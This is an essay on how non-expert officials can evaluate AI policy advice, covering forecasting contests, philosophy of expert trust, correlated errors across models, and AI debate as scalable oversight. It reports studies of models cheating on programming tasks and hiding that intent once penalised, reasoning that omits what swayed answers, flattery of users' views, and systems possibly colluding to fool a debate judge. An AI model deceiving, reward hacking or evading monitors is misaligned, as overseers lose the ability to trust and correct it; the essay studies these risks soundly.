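AI systems now compete in the same kind of forecasting contest as Tetlock's volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions nobody can answer yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. It scores forecasts by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. In the October 2025 results, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. From the trend, the institute projected that AI models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

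Other contests in 2025 had similar results. In the second quarter, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. That summer, a system from Mantic, a British company, finished eighth in a Metaculus tournament against human entrants. Models have improved since then and probably do better now. The human competitors in all of these contests had a record of accurate forecasts. Since subject experts barely beat chance in Tetlock's first study, an AI system could lose to superforecasters and still predict political events better than most professors who study them.

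Forecasting predicts what will happen, but an official who takes policy advice from such a system needs to know how a policy would change what happens. That requires comparing what would happen with the policy to what would happen without it, and only one of these ever takes place.

Accurate forecasts can produce a false counterintuitive claim when people read them as advice. Suppose there are 100 declining cities and 100 growing ones, and a jobs programme raises the chance that employment will rise by 10 percentage points everywhere, from 20 to 30 per cent in declining cities and from 80 to 90 per cent in growing ones. Declining cities want the programme more, so 80 of them adopt it, against 20 of the growing ones. Employment then rises in 42 of the 100 cities with the programme (24 declining and 18 growing) and in 68 of the 100 without it (4 declining and 64 growing). A forecaster who knows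 only whether a city has the programme should say 42 per cent for the first group and 68 per cent for the second. Her forecasts will be accurate, but anyone who reads them as advice will conclude that jobs programmes destroy jobs, although they help in every city. Expansionary austerity involved the same mistake in reverse, because booms reduced deficits and made austerity look good.

Forecasting skill still helps an adviser, because a good forecaster knows how often similar projects finish late and how often recessions come, and she changes her mind when the facts change. But forecasting contests mostly use questions that resolve within days or months, while the dispute over Forrester's housing policy is about what happens after ten years. Contest organisers also choose the questions, whereas an adviser who recommends the best of many policies picks the highest of her own estimates, which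 is therefore likely to be too high (the optimizer's curse).

Direct tests of how well people and AI models predict effects have given mixed results. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) tried 54 programmes to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Behavioural scientists and other judges could not predict which would work best. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked the AI model GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, in which people answer questions after reading different texts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as good as those of the human forecasters they tested. But a survey experiment only records what people say a few minutes after reading something. It cannot measure the effect of demolishing cheap housing, which depends on where families move and whether employers build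 over the following years.

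## How non-experts judge experts, and which tests work on an AI adviser

An official weighing a surprising policy can seldom repeat the adviser's work, so he has to decide whether to trust the adviser. The philosopher John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He argued that such beliefs can be rational. If you have good reasons to think a doctor has good reasons for what she says, you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you could not understand her reasons.

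Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson usually defers to someone she recognises as an expert, and even lets the expert judge her objections. She may decline to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased or acting in bad faith. His argument concerns what to believe, not who should decide. It also assumes that long study of a subject makes people better at answering questions about it. This is plainly true of physics, but the political experts in Tetlock's first study were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, so a layperson had little reason to defer to their forecasts.

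Hardwig thought that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks and must otherwise ask other experts. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), was a little more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: how their arguments fare against each other, how many other experts agree with each, how they are rated by people qualified to judge them (including through credentials), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

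### Winning the argument

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true. But Goldman points out that the novice can see whether each expert rebuts the other's arguments. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

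Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes tests that anyone with a high-school education and web access can apply. Experts must have the right skills, be honest and respond to criticism. To illustrate the last requirement, she imagines an evolution denier who says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier simply repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist.

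This test would have been useful for judging Forrester's group. An official with no training in modelling could see that HUD's committee had asked for data to support the model's relationships and never received it. He could conclude only that nobody had yet given him a reason to believe the relationships, not that they were false.

The test works only if bad advisers fail it more often than good ones. Suppose an official thinks an adviser's claim has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If 95 per cent of human experts with sound claims can give a critic a good answer, and 60 per cent of those with unsound claims can too, a good answer raises his estimate to 61 per cent. A current AI system can produce a fluent and relevant reply to almost any objection in seconds. If it does so for 99 per cent of its sound claims and 97 per cent of its unsound ones, a good answer raises his estimate by only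 half a percentage point. Even a false reply can easily pass, as the denier's would have in Anderson's own example if he had wrongly claimed that two of the whale's supposed ancestors were reptiles.

Checking an adviser's sources is a more useful test. Anderson counts it against an expert's honesty if they repeatedly cite research that does not support their claims. An official can open a study that an AI system cites and check whether it exists and reports what the system attributed to it. This takes an afternoon and little expertise, and works just as well on human experts.

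### The reasons a model gives

Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An official can check this text, but it is less reliable than the equations a critic could check in Forrester's work, because it may leave out what actually determined the answer. Forrester's equations produced his graphs, and anyone who ran them on another computer would have got the same result.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's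 R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, an official reading the reasoning would have found a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had produced it.

Written reasoning can still expose misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. It caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. But when the researchers trained a model with penalties for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating and stopped writing the intention down. Incriminating reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

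These models are now old, and the problem may be getting worse. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

An official can run the same kind of experiment himself instead of relying on the system's reasoning. He could ask an AI system the demolition question 200 times in separate conversations, and mention in half of them that the mayor likes the idea. If the system recommends demolition in 70 of those 100 conversations and in 40 of the other 100, the mayor's opinion is influencing the advice, whatever reasons the system gives. This test would not have worked on Forrester, because he would have remembered the question. The experiment can reveal a bad influence, but it can't show that the advice is correct, because a system may give the same wrong answer every time.

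### When other experts agree

Asking a second expert helps only if the second would sometimes notice the first one's mistakes. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet hearing from a thousand of them adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

As in the previous section, if 30 per cent of surprising proposals are good, an endorsement from an expert who backs 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones raises the chance that a proposal is good to 63 per cent. If a second expert is equally accurate and judges independently, both endorse 192 of every 300 good proposals and 28 of every 700 bad ones, so the chance rises to 87 per cent when both endorse a proposal. If the second expert copies the first, the chance stays at 63 per cent. Goldman showed that it would also stay there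 if the second agreed with the first only 40 per cent of the time, as long as he was just as likely to agree when the first was wrong. Most real experts fall between these extremes. If the second endorses 90 per cent of the good proposals that the first endorsed and 60 per cent of the bad ones, the chance is 72 per cent.

In 1969 a second opinion from Forrester's own group would have added little, because its members shared his method and assumptions. One from a developer who had advised him would also have added little. James Hester's work on urban growth was a better check because he reached his conclusions independently. HUD's committee members had mostly learned the same statistical approach, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

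Independence is harder to find among AI models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

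Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. On Helm, after controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. In the same regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. A city that consults the two best models is therefore likely to choose a pair that makes similar mistakes.

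Some of these shared errors may actually be correct answers. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one and be marked wrong. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers attract almost all models and people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement a researcher expects and which models and questions she includes, and that changing those choices can drastically change the conclusion.

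Later studies found similar patterns in forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model traded in a simulated market, where they were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This figure fits a standard formula for *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

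Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent copies (10 ÷ 7.12). The market got 67.6 per cent of questions right and a single copy got 70.2 per cent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine copies did not measurably improve accuracy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. At 0.78, three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because the study measured error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. Two good forecasters who both give an event a 70 per cent chance will have identical errors if it doesn't happen, even though neither did anything wrong. A fair comparison would need the same correlation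 for independent human forecasters.

The evidence still counts against treating models from different companies as independent sources. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting companies may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. An official could ask several systems questions about his own city that he already knows the answers to, and see whether they get the same ones wrong.

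Shared mistakes could also spread from city to city. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, and good employers would agree to reject them. But 20 cities that consulted 20 AI systems about housing might likewise all make the same mistake, leaving no city that did otherwise to learn from.

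### Credentials and interests

Anderson's scale of expertise runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to researchers who publish on the subject and those who lead it. Forrester was a distinguished engineer, but he would have ranked low on cities, with some credit for his skill in simulation. An official who used this scale in 1969 would have been right to be cautious. The scale can be unfair to an outsider with a good idea, so Anderson does not rely on one person's rank. She tells laypeople to look for a consensus in reviews of the research, surveys of experts and reports by bodies such as national academies, and to suspend judgement while there is none, as was the case with Forrester's housing policy.

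An AI system has no degree and belongs to no profession. Its nearest equivalent is a set of exam results, which are weaker evidence of competence than a person's. Someone who passes a planning exam has usually also spent years on work the exam does not cover, while a model may have seen the questions in training. Ratings by other AI systems have a different weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates better models.

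Anderson's advice about consensus still works when an AI system reports what most researchers think, because the official can check the report against the reviews. The advice doesn't support a surprising claim if the system disagrees with those researchers. Human experts have to examine such a claim first, as they did with Forrester's.

An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5 per cent of the reports funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations. Companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Hardwig noted that suspicion of bias matters more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments for themselves.

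Forrester had a method to promote, and the developers who advised him had made their careers in rebuilding. These interests don't show that he was wrong, but they gave officials a reason to want a second opinion from someone who didn't share them. The developer of an AI system wants governments to use it and has a stake in laws on AI, energy and data centres. An official should therefore trust the system's advice less on a proposed data centre than on a bus lane.

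The developer's interest can also affect advice on subjects the developer does not care about. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. The model may therefore lean towards whatever the official already wants, so he has to look for his own bias as well as the developer's. One way to detect it is to ask the question with and without his opinion and compare the answers.

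### Records that take decades

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence. His example was a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be one, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something other people do not, especially if the questions had so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely.

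Forrester had an excellent record as an engineer but none on cities. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, explains that success in one field is a reason to trust experts in another when the first field relies on the second. Most people cannot judge particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. Forrester's computer, Whirlwind, would have worked just as well if everything he believed about cities had been false. Similarly, an AI system can write a program that runs perfectly and still give bad housing advice.

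Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders cannot test for expertise in it and it has no link to a field where they can. Only an expert can recognise another expert there. He thinks morality and art are likely examples, and suspects that macroeconomics may be one. City policy is not quite an island, because anyone can eventually count the jobs and households, but the count comes years later, after recessions and other policies have also affected it. Nguyen calls such near-islands cognitive swamps, and his example is high finance before the mortgage crash.

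AI systems have a growing record on tasks that take hours and on forecasts that resolve within months, but hardly any on policies that take decades. Suppose good advisers predict the ten-year effect of a policy correctly 80 per cent of the time and mediocre ones 60 per cent. A good adviser then has a 68 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten predictions right, and a mediocre one 17 per cent. If half of all advisers are good, an adviser with such a score has an 80 per cent chance of being good. That is useful evidence, but collecting it would take at least ten years and ten cities willing to try a policy, and by then the company would have replaced the model many times.

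Goldman suggests that people trained by a proven expert are probably good too, and a company's next model might likewise deserve some trust if the previous one proved reliable. This is reasonable if the new model does well on the same short tests, but a change in training might also damage an ability that nobody tests. Testing the model on old policies does not solve the problem, because its training data may include how they turned out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a cluster of forecasts at exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which may mean that some of the answers were in the models' training data.

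Choosing an adviser by his answers can also lead to what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. A person with poor judgement picks advisers who share it, and their advice makes his judgement worse, though he is honestly trying to find a good adviser. An official might try several AI systems and keep the one that seems most sensible about cities. If he is mistaken about cities, he will keep one that shares his mistake, and he will think a system foolish when it rightly contradicts him. Nguyen thinks a student can escape this with a human teacher, because he can recognise that the teacher knows more if the teacher keeps producing arguments that the student, after thinking them over, finds better than his own. But an AI system that argues persuasively for false claims could give him the same impression.

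The official also has to satisfy people who distrust him. Nguyen observes that libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still disagree about which economists are best. The official and his opponents could likewise choose different AI systems, for reasons that seem good to each side. Only tests whose results both sides can understand would help them settle the dispute.

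### What an official can still check

The tests that both sides of a political dispute can use work about as well on an AI system as on Forrester. An official can read the studies the adviser cites, ask who profits from the advice, and score its predictions for the next year or two. With an AI system, he can also repeat a question with irrelevant details changed, which he could not have done with Forrester.

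Credentials, written reasoning and agreement with other models are weaker evidence of reliability for an AI system than for a person, but they can still reveal problems. If two AI systems disagree about demolition, at least one is wrong and the official has reason to look further. Their agreement is less informative, because both may be making the same mistake. Written reasoning that mentions the mayor's wishes also gives the official grounds to distrust the answer, but the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that the answer can be trusted.

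Non-experts can't judge an AI adviser by its fluency, because an AI system argues as smoothly for a false claim as for a true one. They also can't use its track record to judge a forecast of what a city will look like in 20 years, because no AI system in 2026 had a record of such forecasts, and neither did Forrester in 1969.

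## Using AI systems to check AI policy advice

An official who cannot judge an AI system's advice by reading it could ask a second AI system to argue against that advice. The first system can answer almost any objection the official thinks of, but it should have more trouble answering objections from a system with as much knowledge as it has.

This idea is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method closest to the official's needs is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, who knows less than either debater.

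### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A single adviser who favoured Bali might never have mentioned the problem to a traveller who had forgotten about passports.

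A debater who drops an argument and switches to another loses, so the judge hears one line of argument rather than everything that could be said about the two places. A short debate might therefore settle a question whose full answer is very long. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to be tested by experiment.

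In some cases it is clearly true. Suppose one debater claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent asks for a count for each half of the range. If she answers 95 below 500 and 75 above, he says the second count is wrong, and she has to split the upper half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can reject the false total by checking whether that number is prime, without counting any primes himself.

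Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge who can do only quick calculations can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one system's answer directly. Judging a debate between perfect debaters lets the same judge handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. ("Quick" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.) Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy, because real debaters are not perfect and people are not algorithms.

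Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two other programs that saw the whole picture then took turns choosing the pixels. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent, but it was only 74.4 per cent when the second program did not have to name its digit in advance. An adviser who can change her claim partway through is harder to catch, which is another reason to make a modeller write down her prediction before a policy starts.

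OpenAI's researchers meant debate mainly as a way of training AI systems. A developer would reward a system for winning debates, and if lies usually lose, the system should learn to be honest and would no longer need an opponent. Buhl, Pfau and Hilton (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a company might use such training to argue that an AI research assistant will not sabotage its work, and they list research problems to solve first. An official's position is simpler, because he only wants to know whether to believe one piece of advice.

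### Experiments with hidden stories

To test debate, researchers need questions with known answers and judges who know less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge then had to choose between two answers to a hard question about the story, using only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that software had confirmed came from the story.

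For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, a setup researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an official deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in the same position. However, the system is presumably right more than half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the test on stories from the same collection, with AI models as debaters and both people and AI models as judges. They also tested judges with no help. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer out of two.

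| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 gave judges no advantage in the earlier study because it debated poorly. It quoted little from the stories and often repeated the same quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, and judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. But skilled human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time.

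When Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at arguing for true answers than for false ones. Making single advisers more persuasive made judges less accurate. Officials who rely on one system should therefore worry more as systems get better at arguing, but those who listen to two opposed systems may have less reason to worry.

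Both studies depended on quotations that nobody could fake. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Both studies also gave the debaters only one advantage, access to a text that the judge had not read. An AI system that has read thousands of housing studies has that kind of advantage over an official, but it may also reason in ways the official cannot follow.

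In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate two advantages that debaters can have over a judge: more information and greater capability. They tested AI models as judges on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Some sets hid a text from the judge. Others, in mathematics, science and logic, hid nothing, so the debaters' only advantage was greater capability. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser on every set. But where nothing was hidden, judges who were weaker than the debaters did only slightly better with a debate than alone, or no better. Where a text was hidden, judges who were allowed to read it did better than judges who heard a debate about it, which suggests that officials should read a study themselves when they can.

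In one version the adviser chose which answer to argue for, as a real adviser would. It chose correctly on 84 per cent of the questions with no hidden text. The judge found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge was much better at noticing when the adviser was wrong and somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right. An official who relied on debate would therefore reject some good advice as well as bad. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad policy does compared with a missed opportunity.

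### Judges who already have an opinion

Nobody has strong feelings about an obscure science fiction story before reading it, and Michael and colleagues say they did not test judges with firm views or debates on political and ethical questions. But most judges will think a counterintuitive policy claim is wrong before the debate begins. In the earlier study, 29 per cent of the wrong verdicts came partly from the dishonest debater playing on a judge's false intuition. That is a share of only about two dozen debates, but this kind of error matters most for counterintuitive claims.

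*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to a policy dispute, because it tested people's judgement of factual claims about COVID-19. Some judges were chosen because they accepted the scientific consensus and others because they were sceptical of it. Debate made judges more accurate than a single adviser did. The accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when the single adviser argued against their initial beliefs. But debate helped these mainstream judges most. The sceptics, who most needed to change their minds, did about equally well under both methods, though debate did reduce their overconfidence.

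*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had a more encouraging result for human judges. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before they heard the arguments to 57.6 per cent after a debate. A single adviser produced no such gain. Combining several judges' votes, with some weighted more heavily, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

These are real improvements, but judges still got more than four in ten questions wrong after a debate. Earlier examples assumed that 30 per cent of surprising proposals are good. On that assumption, if a judge is right 84 per cent of the time about both good and bad proposals, 69 per cent of the proposals he endorses will be good. If he is right 57.6 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent will be good, little better than the 30 per cent he would get by choosing at random.

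A government might prefer an AI judge, because it costs less than a person and does not get tired. The evidence on how well AI judges do is mixed. The experiments that helped human judges found no significant gain for weaker AI judges, even when several voted together. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable on the narrower question of whether debate helps a weak AI judge give a stronger model useful feedback in training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of competing. This beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest AI judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones, probably because strong judges can learn from seeing the advisers compete. In every arrangement, pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, a limit that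 *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) emphasises.

The gap between judge and debaters will probably grow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. When they simulated a weaker system overseeing one rated 400 points higher, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time. In three other tests, including one where the weaker system had to find a flaw that the stronger one had hidden in a computer program, oversight succeeded between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent of the time. All these rates fell further when the stronger system's advantage was larger.

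Their estimates allow for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain works only about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³).

Debate did best of the four because stronger judges were better at finding the truth and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues warn that this assumes the debaters oppose each other, and that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

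Two systems can also fail to oppose each other when neither is trying to deceive. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides, so that neither is strong enough to lie undetected. But two copies of one model have the same false beliefs, and neither will challenge a premise that both accept. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many errors too. An official could add a human critic with different training, such as a traffic engineer or a tenant, and require one of the systems to argue that critic's objections.

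### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. They found a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which Michael and colleagues describe. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small pieces. Both debaters knew it was wrong somewhere, but neither could say where, so the honest one could not show the judge the error.

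Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides its possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains none. Her opponent has run a standard test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her 1,000 claims is false. He cannot tell which, because the test does not reveal any divisor, and no known method could find one in a reasonable time if the number is the product of two large primes. He can still win by explaining the test, but in a dispute about a city there is usually no such test.

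Large policy models can have the same problem even if nobody intends to deceive. A critic of World3 might be fairly sure that the collapse it predicts is wrong, because so many of its roughly 400 constants and starting values are uncertain, but be unable to say which one produced the collapse. He would lose under the rules of an ordinary debate, because he couldn't point to the error when the modeller asked him to.

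Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a serious problem in their debates. But their debaters could usually settle a question by quoting a few lines of a story, and on average showed the judge only 3.5 per cent of the text. Few policy questions can be settled by quoting a short passage.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. The prover then has to challenge the probability of one claim as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a fault in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

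In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no divisor, which is a fair estimate if one range in 1,000 contains one. The prover cannot identify that range either, so it cannot show that any estimate is wrong. The critic no longer has to find the flaw to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average with about as much computing effort as a dishonest prover.

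As a result, some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on all 20 of its independent steps being right. If each step is 97 per cent likely, the conclusion has a 54 per cent chance of being right, but if each is 95 per cent likely, the chance is only 36 per cent. Nobody can tell 95 from 97 per cent when the steps concern how employers or tenants will behave, so nobody can tell from such an argument whether the conclusion is more likely true than false.

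Counterintuitive claims often rest on long chains of this kind, in which a policy changes one thing, which changes another, and so on to a surprising result. Under the prover-estimator rules, such an argument would fail even if it were true. An argument could succeed if it rested on several separate pieces of evidence, any of which could be wrong without much damage to the rest. This seems a sensible rule for policy, although Forrester would have said that it excludes the kind of knowledge his simulations were meant to supply.

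### Proofs that a computer can check

An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. Mathematicians can now prevent such errors by writing the theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms or from results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

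Without a formal check, a surprising result from an AI system depends on expert review. When OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without experts. That August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. This time every argument had a formal version. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and the model then translated each one into Lean. Lean users mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained none.

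In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, and the company said that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician can accept a theorem with a Lean proof even if she distrusts the company, the model and everyone who worked on it. She still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the manuscript's claim, since a program can correctly prove a slightly different theorem. But the statement may be only a few lines long when the proof is hundreds.

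A proof assistant could therefore check less of the argument for a surprising policy than of the proof of a surprising theorem. It could confirm the arithmetic of the toy district, for example, but not that poor households move for the reasons the example assumes, which is what Forrester's critics disputed. In mathematics, people can agree on the axioms at the start and derive everything else from them, but the assumptions in a policy argument are claims about the world that have to be checked against evidence.

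### Whether to close a bridge

An invented case shows how far a debate could help with this. An official in a city with three road bridges asks an AI system how to shorten journeys. The system's advice, which has six parts, is to close the middle bridge, Mill Bridge, to cars, because cars coming off it block a junction that traffic from the other two has to cross. Most residents expect the closure to lengthen queues. The official asks a second system to argue against the closure.

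| Part of the advice | What a debate could do |
| --- | --- |
| 42,000 cars cross the river each day, 12,000 of them on Mill Bridge | Settle it from the traffic counters' records |
| If 4,000 drivers stop crossing by car, the other two bridges will carry 19,000 cars each, below the 20,000 at which queues form | Settle the arithmetic |
| Traffic fell in 9 of the 11 cities that closed a central bridge | Settle what happened there and which cities are missing |
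| 4,000 of the drivers who use Mill Bridge will stop crossing by car | Narrow the range |
| In ten years the city centre will have more shops and jobs | Show how uncertain the forecast is |
| Quieter streets are worth a longer journey for some drivers | Supply facts, but not settle it |

Debate works as well for the traffic counts as for prime numbers. If the second system disputes the yearly total for Mill Bridge, the first can give a total for each half of the year, then for each half of the disputed half, and so on. After at most nine rounds they disagree about a single day, and the official can look up the count for that day, so he has to trust only the counters.

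An opponent is useful because it can bring up past cases that the first system left out. Over half of the errors that Michael and colleagues found with single human advisers occurred because the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest one. The official might read the reports on all 11 cities, find that the first system had described them correctly, and be impressed. Its opponent could name five more cities that had closed a bridge, and traffic had fallen in only one of them. That lowers the record to 10 out of 16, which the official can confirm by reading five more reports. The two systems might still disagree about whether those cities resemble his own, and he would have to judge that himself.

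A good critic would also show him that the advice depends on how many drivers give up the trip. If 4,000 do, the two remaining bridges have room to spare. If only 1,000 do, each bridge must carry 20,500 cars, and the residents who expected queues were right. The closure works only if at least 2,000 drivers, one in six of those who use Mill Bridge, stop crossing by car. The debate cannot establish how many will stop, but it turns a vague disagreement about whether the idea is absurd into a specific question about that number. The city could learn more about the answer by closing the bridge for three months than by hearing further arguments.

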